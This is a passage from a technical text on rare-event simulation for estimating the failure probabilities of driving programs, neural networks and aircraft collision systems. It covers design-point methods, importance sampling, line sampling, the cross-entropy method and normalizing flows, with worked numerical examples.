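Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, extended this guarantee to some trained models. They consider inputs with a normal distribution and a predictor g that is *piecewise linear*, meaning that its input space divides into pieces on which g is linear. This includes random forests and networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Failure means that g(x) reaches a threshold γ. Their procedure finds every dominating point:

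1. Find the failure with the highest nominal density.
2. Set aside all failures beyond the plane through that point.
3. Find the most likely failure among the rest, and repeat until none remain.
4. Sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at the points found.

Each search is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, so the network can be written as a set of linear constraints. Bai and colleagues prove that M/μ² then grows at most polynomially in γ if g can exceed every threshold, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

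In a test on a small random forest with two inputs, the standard deviation of one weighted sample rose from about 2.5 to 5 times μ with this proposal as the failure became rarer, and from 5 to 40 times μ with uniform sampling. In the rarest case, a 10% relative error therefore requires about 2,500 samples with this proposal, compared with about 160,000 with uniform sampling.

Finding all the dominating points takes most of the computation. The same team later tried to do this for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The network had only two layers of 20 units, but each image had 784 pixels, and a failure was a wrong answer after random noise was added. After a week, the search had found 100 dominating points and was far from finished.

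The missing points made little difference in that experiment. Proposals with between 1 and 41 points gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever the failure was common enough to count. In a separate test on a ten-step random walk, a proposal with one dominating point gave an estimate of (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸, and a mixture of all ten gave (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸, an interval about twice as wide.

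The 2021 paper therefore proposes *probabilistic efficiency*, which requires only that the estimate be close to μ with high probability at a moderate sample size. A proposal tilted only toward the most likely failure can meet this criterion even if the estimator's variance is huge. The argument depends on the other failures being much less likely, and the paper warns that the estimate may be too low when they are not. It recommends the older criteria whenever an analyst can find all the dominating points.

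### Why the guarantees rarely reach a black-box system

The 2020 proof applies only when the network's weights are known, its inputs are normally distributed, and failure is defined by its output alone. A driving program in a simulator usually meets none of these conditions. Its developer may not share the weights, and a crash depends on vehicle physics and hundreds of successive decisions. Even if the physics were linear, running the network at 100 time steps would multiply the number of 0-or-1 variables by 100. The proof does not apply to language models because their inputs are text.

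Logarithmic efficiency also describes only limiting behavior, so it doesn't guarantee that a proposal will work well for the one system and threshold a tester has. In the normal example, a proposal with M/μ² = 1,000,000γ would be logarithmically efficient, yet at γ = 4 it would need 400 million samples, over a hundred times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

When an algorithm learns the proposal from samples, as the cross-entropy method does, the proposal is itself random. Tuffin and Ridder (2012) argue in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques* that the usual efficiency properties do not fit such estimators. Arief and colleagues add that the cross-entropy method needs a family of proposals flexible enough for the failure region and a search that converges within that family. They also note that efficiency is hard to prove for the usual version of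 the method.

Their own method guarantees an upper bound on μ instead of estimating it exactly. They train a classifier on simulated runs to mark out a region that is certain to contain every failure, then apply the dominating-point method to that region. With high probability, the estimate falls below μ by at most a chosen fraction, and the required number of runs grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). A weak classifier makes the bound too high, but the bound is still valid.

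The certainty comes from assuming that if an encounter causes a failure, every encounter at least as extreme in all its inputs does too. One safe run then shows that all milder encounters are safe. The assumption is plausible when the inputs are braking force and closing speed and the controller is simple. It is much harder to defend for a trained network, which may handle an emergency stop correctly but misjudge a gentler one.

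## Building a proposal around the most likely failure

Structural engineers seldom have a formula for the failure region, so they search numerically for the most likely failure. Its position alone gives a rough estimate of the failure probability, and sampling around that point gives a better one. The same procedure can work on a driving program if its performance function is smooth enough for the search.

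### Putting every input on the same scale

The analyst first replaces each input x with a standard normal variable u. For independent inputs,

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

where F(x) is the nominal probability of a value no greater than x, and Φ is the same function for a standard normal variable. Suppose the deceleration of the car ahead has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 m/s². It exceeds 6.9 m/s² in one encounter out of 1,000, and a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 equally rarely, so 6.9 m/s² becomes u = 3.09.

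For correlated normal inputs, *Efficient Computation of Upper Probabilities of Failure Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (Fetz, 2017) uses x = m + Cu, where m holds the means and C is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix (a triangular matrix whose product with its transpose is the covariance matrix). Other kinds of dependence require transforming the inputs one at a time using conditional distributions. An input with only a few possible values, such as the type of vehicle ahead, has no smooth equivalent, so the analyst can run a separate search for each value.

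The nominal density is now proportional to exp(−½‖u‖²), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the most likely failure is the one nearest the origin. Engineers call this point the *design point*, u*, and call its distance the *reliability index*, β.

Cornell's earlier index divided the mean of the safety margin by its standard deviation. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains that this amounts to approximating the margin by a straight line at the average inputs. The result depends on how the analyst writes the margin. Suppose the gap to the car ahead has a mean of 20 metres, the stopping distance has a mean of 10 metres, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The car crashes if the stopping distance exceeds the gap. If the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, Cornell's index is 3.54.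 If it is the gap divided by the stopping distance, minus 1, the index is 2.24. Both margins describe the same crashes, but the corresponding normal tail probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.013.

Hasofer and Lind's *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) removed this ambiguity by measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself, which stays the same however the analyst writes the margin. Here β is 3.54 either way. At the design point the gap and the stopping distance are both 15 metres, each 2.5 standard deviations from its mean.

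### The first-order estimate and the effect of curvature

The *first-order reliability method* replaces the failure boundary with the flat plane that touches it at the design point. The probability of landing beyond that plane is

μ ≈ Φ(−β)

In the gap example the boundary is flat, so the formula gives the exact answer, 0.0002. The design point also shows how much each input matters. The squared components of u*/β add up to 1, and here each is 0.5, so the gap and the stopping distance matter equally.

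The method is a standard solution in structural reliability mainly because it takes little computation, according to *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012). Chiron (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis on failure probabilities that it needs fewer than a hundred evaluations of the performance function when gradients are available. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, found it extremely accurate on test cases with exact solutions. But the analyst has almost no way to determine its error on a black-box system, which Chiron considers the method's major weakness.

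The error comes from curvature. If the boundary bends away from the origin, the plane includes safe encounters and the estimate is too high. If it bends toward the origin, the plane leaves out failures and the estimate is too low. Breitung's formula corrects for this:

μ ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

Here the κᵢ are the principal curvatures of the boundary at the design point, positive where the boundary bends away from the origin. The formula becomes exact as β grows. Computing the curvatures requires second derivatives, and 300 inputs give 45,150 distinct ones.

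In a driving example with two transformed inputs, u₁ is how hard the car ahead brakes and u₂ is the error in that car's measured sideways position. An error in either direction delays the driving program's reaction, so the program's car crashes when u₁ ≥ 4 − 0.1u₂². The design point is (4, 0) and β is 4. The table compares this boundary with a straight one and one that bends the other way.

| Crash when | True μ | First-order estimate | Breitung's formula |
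|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ ≥ 4 + 0.1u₂² (bends away) | 2.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.36 × 10⁻⁵ |
| u₁ ≥ 4 (straight) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| u₁ ≥ 4 − 0.1u₂² (bends toward) | 6.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.08 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first-order estimate is the same in all three rows because it uses only β. For the driving example, it is half the true failure probability, so a developer who relied on it would approve a program that exceeds a release limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

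### Sampling around the design point

Importance sampling removes this error. Schuëller and Stix (1987), in *A critical appraisal of methods to determine failure probabilities*, centred a normal proposal on the design point. Analysts usually give it a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, because they have no good rule for choosing anything else. It is the tilted normal from the previous section with θ = u*, so the weight of a draw u is

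w(u) = exp(β²/2 − u*·u)

which is exp(8 − 4u₁) in the driving example. Each draw goes back through the transformation to give an actual encounter for the simulator to run. The method is also available commercially. Ansys, in the manual page *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)*, describes a version that moves the mean to the design point and keeps the original variances and correlations.

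The estimate is unbiased whatever the curvature. It also tolerates errors in the search. If the search stops at a distance of 4.2 instead of 4, the first-order estimate drops by more than half, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but a proposal centred at 4.2 is about as efficient as one centred at 4. Curvature does affect the number of draws needed for a 10% relative error:

| Boundary | Draws, standard deviation 1 | Draws, standard deviation 2 in u₂ |
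|---|---|---|
| Bends away | 530 | 1,000 |
| Straight | 450 | 730 |
| Bends toward | 37,000 | 470 |

The 37,000 comes from rare failures far to the side. At u₂ = 5.5 the boundary has curved in to about u₁ = 1, where a failing draw has a weight of about 60, nearly a million times μ. Draws that far out turn up less than once in a million, so most experiments contain none. Those experiments give, on average, an estimate very slightly too low and a computed relative error much too small. Doubling the spread in u₂ makes such draws more common, so their weights are small. For the other two boundaries, doubling the spread requires at most about twice as many draws, which is reasonable when the analyst does not know which way the boundary bends.

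With few inputs, the analyst can also use β alone. No failure lies closer to the origin than the design point, so the analyst needs to sample only the region outside the circle of radius 4, which has a nominal probability of exp(−8), or 0.00034. In the driving example, 19% of these draws fail, and about 420 draws give a 10% relative error. Chiron describes this method, *radial-based importance sampling*, and warns that overestimating β makes the estimate too low, because the excluded circle then contains failures.

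### Line sampling

*Line sampling* uses only the direction of the design point. In the driving example it works as follows:

1. Draw u₂ from its nominal distribution.
2. Keep u₂ fixed and increase u₁ until the car crashes. Call the crossing value b.
3. Record Φ(−b), the probability that u₁ exceeds b.
4. Repeat, and average the recorded probabilities.

A line at u₂ = 0 crosses the boundary at 4 and contributes 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A line at u₂ = 2 crosses at 3.6 and contributes 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Every line therefore adds information, whereas a single draw in ordinary importance sampling may be safe and add none. With more inputs, step 1 draws a random point on the plane through the origin perpendicular to the design direction.

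One line gives the exact answer for the straight boundary. For a 10% relative error, the boundary that bends away from the origin needs 13 lines, and the one that bends toward it needs about 1,000. Finding each crossing takes several runs, so at six runs per line the totals are about 80 and 6,000 runs.

Chiron traces the method to Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, who in 1988 used importance sampling to correct the remaining error in second-order estimates. The estimate stays unbiased even if the direction is poor, provided each line crosses the boundary only once and the search locates the crossing accurately. However, a poor direction increases the number of lines needed. *Impact probability computation of Near-Earth Objects using Monte Carlo Line Sampling* (2019) tested this on asteroids by tilting the direction. For 2010 RF₁₂, the loss of efficiency was limited because the impact probability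 is high and the tilted lines still crossed most of the impact region.

### Several design points

Suppose the car also crashes when the car ahead accelerates unexpectedly, at u₁ ≤ −4.2. The total failure probability, including failures beyond the straight boundary at 4, is then 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the new failure mode accounts for 30% of it. A proposal centred at 4 will practically never produce a draw below −4.2, so its estimate will be 30% too low. If such a draw occurred, its weight would be more than ten billion. Bai and colleagues warned of such large weights in their 2020 work on neural networks.

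The remedy is again a mixture, with one normal at each design point. Chiron gives each normal a share proportional to its first-order probability Φ(−βₖ), so the shares here are 70% and 30%. About 460 draws are then enough for a 10% relative error, hardly more than for a single failure mode. Modes much farther away matter little to the estimate. A design point at distance 5 adds only about 1% to the probability from one at distance 4, unless its boundary bends strongly toward the origin.

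Finding all the design points is harder than sampling from them. Chiron describes a procedure by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian (1998):

1. Find the nearest failure.
2. Add a smooth bulge to the performance function around it, so that the search treats the area as safe.
3. Start again on the opposite side of the origin.
4. Stop when the search returns to the edge of an earlier bulge.

In a two-dimensional illustration, Chiron finds all four design points this way, using bulges with a radius of 1.1β. With that radius, the procedure can reject a design point up to 67 degrees away from one it has already found, so it may count two modes in similar directions as one. Meeting the stopping rule also doesn't prove that the procedure has found every mode.

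### What the search needs from the performance function

A typical search fits a plane to the performance function f at the current point, moves to the point nearest the origin where that plane reaches the threshold, and repeats. This requires gradients, which simulators seldom supply, so the analyst has to estimate them by changing one input at a time and rerunning the simulation. With 300 inputs (three for each of 100 time steps), one gradient takes 301 runs and 20 search steps take 6,020, far more than the sampling that follows. The analyst must also fix the simulator's random seeds, or the differences between runs may be mostly noise. Evolutionary search, as in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023), can work without gradients but usually takes many evaluations.

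Gradients take little compute for a neural network alone, and deep learning software computes them automatically, as Tit, Furon and Rousset note in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. An *adversarial attack*, which looks for a small change to an input that makes a network answer wrongly, is close to a search for the design point. If the nominal distribution adds independent normal noise of equal size to every pixel, the smallest change that causes a wrong answer is the design point. Tit and Furon use attacks to choose the proposal in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (2024). They report accurate estimates for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, but the method cannot handle the larger images of the ImageNet collection. It also depends on the attack finding a failure,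 and an attack can miss one that exists.

In a complete driving program, f often has jumps. Suppose the smallest time to collision is 6 − 0.5u seconds, where u is the transformed braking input, and a crash means less than 0.5 seconds. The first step of the search follows the slope and places the boundary at u = 11, where the first-order probability is 2 × 10⁻²⁸. But the perception network loses track of the car ahead once u reaches 3.5, and the time to collision is then 0.2 seconds, so the true failure probability is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The run at u = 11 fails, but f is flat there, so its gradient gives no direction back to the boundary. Testing points between 0 and 11 would soon locate the jump. But with many inputs, this finds only where one line crosses the boundary, which may be far from the design point.

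Flat regions also cause problems on the safe side. A sensor error may not affect the drive until it is large enough to hide a pedestrian, and until then the gradient is zero. Some simulators report only whether the run failed, which makes f flat everywhere except at the boundary. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) addresses these cases by choosing test points one after another.

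Networks can also have many local minima, which are failures closer to the origin than any nearby failure. In a piecewise linear network, the failure boundary can change direction from one piece to the next, so searches from different starting points may stop at different failures. The small digit-recognition network in the previous section had at least 100 dominating points.

### Choosing between a design-point search and an adaptive method

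The design-point search is usually the better choice when f is smooth, engineers know the main ways the system can fail, and either gradients are available or there are few inputs. A simple controller that follows another car may meet these conditions. The search and sampling together then take perhaps 500 runs, whereas importance sampling in general often needs at least a thousand, according to *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2020). The first-order estimate alone is good enough for comparing early designs, but a release decision also needs the sampling step.

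An adaptive method is better when f has jumps or when the failure modes are unknown. Another reason not to rely on the design point is that, with hundreds of inputs, most failures can lie far from it. In structural engineering, Bucher's adaptive sampling (1988) and Melchers's search-based importance sampling (1990) already used the samples themselves to locate the failure region. *A review and assessment of importance sampling methods for reliability analysis* (Tabandeh, Jia and Gardoni, 2022) surveys the methods now available.

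Adaptive methods can still miss failure modes. Chiron notes that the cross-entropy method with a mixture proposal requires choosing the number of components in advance, and that choosing too few can leave out a failure region. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither gradients nor the number of modes, and reports accurate estimates on test problems with several modes. An analyst can also, as Chiron does, search for design points first and use them to build an initial proposal, which the cross-entropy method then improves.

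## Adapting the proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by repeated sampling. It needs only a performance function that ranks the runs, not gradients or a formula for the failure region. Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm looked for the proposal that gives the estimate the smallest variance. According to *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005) by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, a simple change to that algorithm produced the cross-entropy method, which also works for optimization.

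### From the zero-variance proposal to a weighted fit

The analyst chooses a family of proposals q_θ, such as normal distributions with mean θ, and looks for the member closest to the zero-variance proposal q*. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, another name for the relative entropy that Choi and Glynn connect to the sample size:

D = ∫ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q_θ(x)) dx = ∫ q*(x) log q*(x) dx − ∫ q*(x) log q_θ(x) dx

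Only the last integral depends on θ, so the best θ makes it as large as possible. Substituting q*(x) = I(x)p(x)/μ turns it into

(1/μ) ∫ I(x) p(x) log q_θ(x) dx

The factor 1/μ does not affect which θ is best, so the analyst can drop it and no longer needs to know μ. Importance sampling then estimates the integral from draws x₁, …, x_N from any current proposal q, and the analyst chooses θ to maximize

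Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ)

This is a maximum-likelihood fit to the failing runs, with each run given its importance weight w(xᵢ) to correct for how often the current proposal produces that kind of failure. If q_θ is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the solution is the weighted average of the failing runs, Σ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ).

### Why the method does not minimize the variance

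De Boer and colleagues minimize the divergence because this often has a closed-form solution, while minimizing the variance generally takes complicated numerical optimization. M/μ², which sets the number of runs, is the average of q*(x)/q_θ(x) over draws from q*, and D is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so M/μ² is at least exp(D). A proposal with a large divergence is therefore always poor, but one with a small divergence can still need many runs.

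For estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, minimising the divergence and minimising the variance give nearly the same proposal. The divergence is smallest when the proposal is centred at 4.23, and the variance is smallest when it is centred at 4.12. Either proposal needs about 450 draws for a 10% relative error.

The two criteria lead to very different proposals when the family does not suit the failures. In the earlier example, failures occur at u₁ ≥ 4 and u₁ ≤ −4.2. If the proposal is a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, minimizing the divergence puts its mean at 1.66, between the two failure modes. A failure at −4.2 then has a weight of about 4,300. The logarithm of that weight is only 8.4, so it hardly affects D, but the weight itself dominates M. The estimate needs 4.4 billion draws, about 2,000 times as many as plain Monte Carlo.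 Minimizing the variance would put the mean at about 0.1, which is almost plain Monte Carlo. A single normal distribution cannot cover both modes efficiently under either criterion, so a mixture is needed.

### The algorithm

The weighted fit needs failures, and the first round of sampling usually contains none. The cross-entropy method therefore starts with an easier threshold and tightens it:

1. Set the first proposal equal to the nominal distribution p.
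2. Draw N samples from the current proposal, run the simulator on each, and sort the runs by f.
3. Take the worst fraction ρ of the runs. The value of f that separates them from the rest is the intermediate threshold. If it is already past the true threshold γ, use γ instead.
4. Give each run that reaches the threshold the weight p(x)/q(x), where q is the proposal that produced it.
5. Fit the next proposal to these weighted runs.
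6. If desired, move only part of the way from the old parameters to the new ones, which is called *smoothing*.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold in step 3 equals γ.
8. Draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute the usual weighted estimate of μ.

The weights in step 4 always correct the samples back to the nominal distribution p, not to the previous proposal. Each fit therefore approximates p restricted to runs past the current threshold, and the last fit approximates q*.

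For a standard normal variable above 4, with ρ = 0.1, a fixed standard deviation of 1 and N so large that chance plays no part, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Mean of the proposal sampled | Draws above 4 | Threshold | Fitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |
| Final sample | 4.23 | 59% | 4 | none |

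In round 2, for example, 10% of draws from a normal centred at 1.76 exceed 1.76 + 1.28 = 3.04. The fitted mean is 3.32, the average of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds 3.04. With 1,000 runs per round, the whole procedure needs about 3,450 runs to reach a 10% relative error, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Because the method only ranks runs, it can also handle the driving program that lost track of the car ahead at u = 3.5. The design-point search jumped to u = 11 on that program. The intermediate thresholds are 5.36 and 4.48 seconds. In the third round, 43% of the runs crash, and the fitted mean is 3.75.

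De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm by estimating the probability that the shortest route through a network of five links with random lengths is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a 3% relative error. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long. The fitted parameters also indicate which links matter. The mean length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third rose only from 0.1 to 0.13.

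### Why the final estimate needs a fresh sample

Computing μ̂ from the last round of fitting would save runs, but the estimate is biased if those draws are weighted as if they came from the newly fitted proposal. In the normal example, the draws came from a proposal centred at 3.32. Weighting them as if they came from the new one, centred at 4.23, gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ on average, a third too low, and more draws don't reduce this bias.

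Using the correct density removes that error but leaves a smaller one. The algorithm stops at the first round in which at least a fraction ρ of the runs fail, so it tends to stop on rounds with unusually many failures. A fresh sample avoids both errors because the proposal is fixed before the analyst draws the sample.

Each round of fitting can use far fewer runs than the final sample. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, suggest 1,000 runs per round and 100,000 for the final sample. If the simulator needs a lot of compute, the analyst would choose the size of the final sample based on the relative error required.

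### Choosing ρ and the sample size

De Boer and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1 for ρ, and Corso and colleagues report values up to 0.2 in safety work. A smaller ρ takes fewer rounds. The normal example takes two rounds with ρ = 0.01, three with ρ = 0.1 and twelve with ρ = 0.5. But with 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, the first fit uses only ten runs.

When there are many inputs, fitting the proposal to too few runs can greatly increase the number of draws the final estimate needs. Suppose the normal example has another 100 standard normal inputs that do not affect failure. Their fitted means should be zero, but with k equally weighted runs each is off by about 1/√k. The final estimate then needs roughly exp(s) times as many draws, where s is the sum of the squared errors.

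With 10,000 runs per round and ρ = 0.1, the first fit uses 1,000 runs, s is about 0.1, and the later fits are about as accurate. The final estimate then needs about 10% more draws. With 1,000 runs per round, s is about 1 after the first fit. The weights in the second round are then more uneven, so the second fit is worse than the first, and the errors grow from round to round. If s reaches 5, the final estimate needs about 150 times as many draws.

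Kroese and colleagues give an example in which this error affects the estimate. Each of 80 components fails independently with probability 0.1, and the rare event is that at least 48 fail. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 samples per round, the algorithm finished in five rounds. A typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a computed relative error of 30%, while the true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. They report that using 100,000 samples per round would improve the result considerably.

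They also tried fitting the proposal to approximate draws from q*, which they generated with a Markov chain that moves from one failure to another. This needs only one fit and no weights. With 10,000 draws, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ and the relative error was 1%. For a driving simulator, though, checking each move of the chain may require another run.

### Choosing the step size

Smoothing sets the new parameters to αθ̂ + (1 − α)θ_old, where θ̂ is the fitted value. De Boer and colleagues found that values of α between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best for optimization. They smooth mainly because a fitted probability of exactly zero usually stays at zero.

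A fitted probability of zero can break the covering condition for an estimate of μ. Suppose cut-ins should make up 1% of a fit to 100 equally weighted runs. There is a 37% chance that the runs include no cut-in, in which case the fitted probability is zero. Later rounds then cannot draw a cut-in, so the final estimate leaves out every crash that involves one.

With α = 0.7, five rounds without a cut-in reduce its probability to 0.24% of the nominal value. The probability is still positive, so the covering condition holds, but the final sample will probably contain no cut-ins. A fixed minimum probability is safer. Smoothing also slows the algorithm. With α = 0.5, the normal example takes five rounds instead of three and ends at a mean of 3.73, which needs about 490 draws.

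### Choosing the family, and keeping it wide enough

Most applications use *exponential families*, which include the normal, exponential, Poisson, gamma and binomial distributions. The weighted fit then selects the distribution in the family whose averages equal the weighted averages of the runs. For a discrete input, such as the type of vehicle ahead, the fitted probability of each type is its share of the total weight. Corso and colleagues also describe piecewise exponential distributions, which are more flexible but can still be fitted in closed form. Homem-de-Mello's *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* (2007) works with general functions instead of a specific family and establishes some convergence properties for the resulting method.

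A more flexible family can make the estimate worse. If the analyst fits the standard deviation as well as the mean in the normal example, the algorithm takes five rounds instead of three, because each proposal is narrower than the one before and its samples extend less far beyond its mean. The final proposal, with a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22, is the best normal fit to q*, but its density falls off so much faster than p that the weights are unbounded and the estimate has infinite variance.

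The computed relative error will rarely reveal this. Draws above 5 are so uncommon under this proposal that, in most samples, the computed error suggests about 70 draws are enough for a 10% relative error. A draw at 5.5 would have a weight of about 2, which is more than 60,000 times μ. The estimate usually misses little here, because less than 1% of the failure probability lies above 5, but it could miss much more for an input with a second failure mode farther out.

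The estimator's variance is finite only if the proposal's standard deviation stays above 0.71. Estimation takes about 340 draws with the standard deviation held at 0.8, compared with 450 at 1. It is therefore worth setting a lower limit on the standard deviation before the first round.

### When the threshold stops moving

Each fit depends on p and the current threshold, so if the threshold stays the same, the fit does too, apart from sampling noise. The threshold can stay the same when f has flat regions. Suppose the time to collision is 6 seconds if a sensor error u is below 0, 4 seconds if u is between 0 and 4, and 0.3 seconds if u is above 4. The first threshold is 4 seconds and the fitted mean is 0.80. In the second round, only 0.07% of the draws exceed 4, so the threshold for the worst 10% is again 4 seconds and the mean stays at 0.80.

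The remedy is to use a performance function that changes before a crash happens, such as the perception system's confidence that it sees a pedestrian. Otherwise ρ has to be below 0.0007, and each round needs well over 100,000 runs to get 100 failures.

The algorithm can also stall when f changes smoothly. In the example with failures at 4 and −4.2, suppose f measures the distance to the nearer failure. With ρ = 0.1, the worst runs come from both sides and nearly cancel in the average, so the mean settles at about 0.40 and the threshold never gets halfway to failure. With ρ = 0.005, the algorithm finishes with a mean of 1.66, but the estimate then needs 4.4 billion draws. With few runs per round, chance may push the proposal so far toward 4 that it produces no draws near −4.2. The algorithm then finishes normally, but the estimate is 30% too low.

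*Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy* (Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, 2002) studies a two-stage version of the method. De Boer and colleagues report that Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein proved that, under mild conditions, a version that adjusts ρ and N as it runs finishes in a finite number of rounds and finds the best parameters as the sample grows. But the best parameters within a family can still be poor, as the mean of 1.66 illustrates. De Boer and colleagues also caution that such limiting results do not always explain how the algorithm behaves at practical sample sizes.

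### Replacing the failure indicator with a smooth function

In the basic algorithm, with ρ = 0.1, at least nine runs in ten usually contribute nothing to a fit before the last round. The *improved cross-entropy method* uses all of them. It replaces the indicator I(x) with

Φ((γ − f(x))/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A run exactly at the threshold counts as 0.5, a run one σ short of it counts as 0.16, and a run far beyond it counts as almost 1. As σ shrinks to zero, the function becomes the original indicator.

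The true threshold γ now stays fixed, and σ decreases each round. In the normal example, σ values of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give fitted means of 0.98, 2.21, 3.42 and 3.99, which approach 4.23.

In each round, the algorithm picks σ to keep the combined weights, Φ((γ − f(x))/σ) times p(x)/q(x), from becoming too uneven. A common rule is to keep their standard deviation at 1.5 times their mean. For 1,000 runs, this gives an *effective sample size* (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) of about 310, compared with about 80 in the second round of the basic algorithm. The rounds end when the smooth function is close enough to the indicator on the sampled runs. The final estimate again uses a fresh sample and the true indicator.

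The smooth function still depends on f to distinguish near misses from safe runs, so it does not help if f is flat. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, use nearly the same name for a different variation. Theirs is for problems with many inputs and addresses *weight degeneracy*, in which a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

### Aircraft collision risk

A suitable proposal for simulated aircraft encounters is hard to choose by hand, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to adapt one. Kim and Kochenderfer used the method to estimate collision risk in 2016, two years before O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to highway driving. Kim's 2016 thesis, *Optimal planning with rare catastrophic events*, also limits the weights and selects variables to reduce the variance, and reports significant improvements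 in performance.

Limiting the importance weights during the fitting rounds prevents a few encounters from dominating a fit. This doesn't bias the final estimate, which is unbiased for any proposal that covers the failures. Limiting the weights in the final estimate itself would bias it downward.

Selecting variables means adapting only the inputs that affect the risk and leaving the rest at their nominal distributions. In the example with 100 irrelevant inputs, those inputs then add no variance to the weights, because an input with the same distribution under p and q contributes a factor of 1 to every weight. Omitting an input that affects the risk can leave failures rare under the proposal or make their weights very uneven.

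### The same algorithm without weights

Many descriptions and software packages present the cross-entropy method as an optimizer. Like the estimator, the optimizer samples, keeps the best fraction ρ and refits, but it leaves out the weights and produces no final estimate. De Boer and colleagues use it to divide networks into two parts, plan routes and find a path through a maze. They explain that the starting distribution is arbitrary in optimization, so weights relative to it would be meaningless. A tester can use this version for falsification by minimizing f.

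Using the optimizer to build a proposal for estimating μ is riskier. In the normal example, each round without weights adds 1.76 to the mean, because the fit does not favor the more likely failures. If the algorithm does not stop at the true threshold, the mean reaches about 8.8 after five rounds, and an accurate estimate needs about 30 million draws, roughly ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

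## Learning the proposal with neural networks

The cross-entropy method finds the best member of the family the analyst chose, but for some systems every member of the usual families is a poor proposal. The failure region may form a ring around the origin or consist of several separate pieces. Failures can also depend on timing. Suppose the driving program crashes if the car ahead brakes hard while spray covers the camera, which can happen at any of 100 time steps. A neural network can directly represent the rule "brake when the camera is covered". A proposal that fixes each step's braking probability in advance cannot, so it has to make hard braking common at every step or use a mixture with one component for each step.

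A learned proposal must produce samples quickly and give the exact density q(x) of each one, which is needed to compute the importance weight p(x)/q(x). If the network's computed density is always 25% too high, every weight is 20% too low and so is the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct the error.

### Normalizing flows

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples through an invertible function. It draws z from a standard normal distribution and computes x = T(z). With one input, the density of x is

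q(x) = φ(z)/|T′(z)|, where z = T⁻¹(x)

and φ is the standard normal density. Where T stretches the line by a factor of 2, the same probability covers twice the length, so the density halves.

In the earlier example, a standard normal variable fails above 4, with probability μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and an exponential variable that starts at 4 with rate 4 is a nearly perfect proposal. To produce this proposal, a flow has to learn from samples a function like T(z) = 4 − ¼ log Φ(−z), which turns a standard normal z into that exponential variable. For example, T maps z = 0 to x = 4.173. The slope of T at z = 0 is 0.199, so the proposal density at x is 0.399/0.199 = 2.0. The nominal density at x is 6.59 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a weight of 3.30 × 10⁻⁵, only 4% above μ.

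With many inputs, the slope becomes the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives. For 300 inputs this generally takes millions of operations per sample, so designers build flows from *coupling layers*, which split the inputs into halves a and b:

x_a = z_a

x_b = z_b × exp(s(z_a)) + t(z_a)

Here s and t are neural networks. Inverting the layer only requires subtracting t and dividing by exp(s), and the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Later layers swap the two halves, and the log-determinants of the layers add up.

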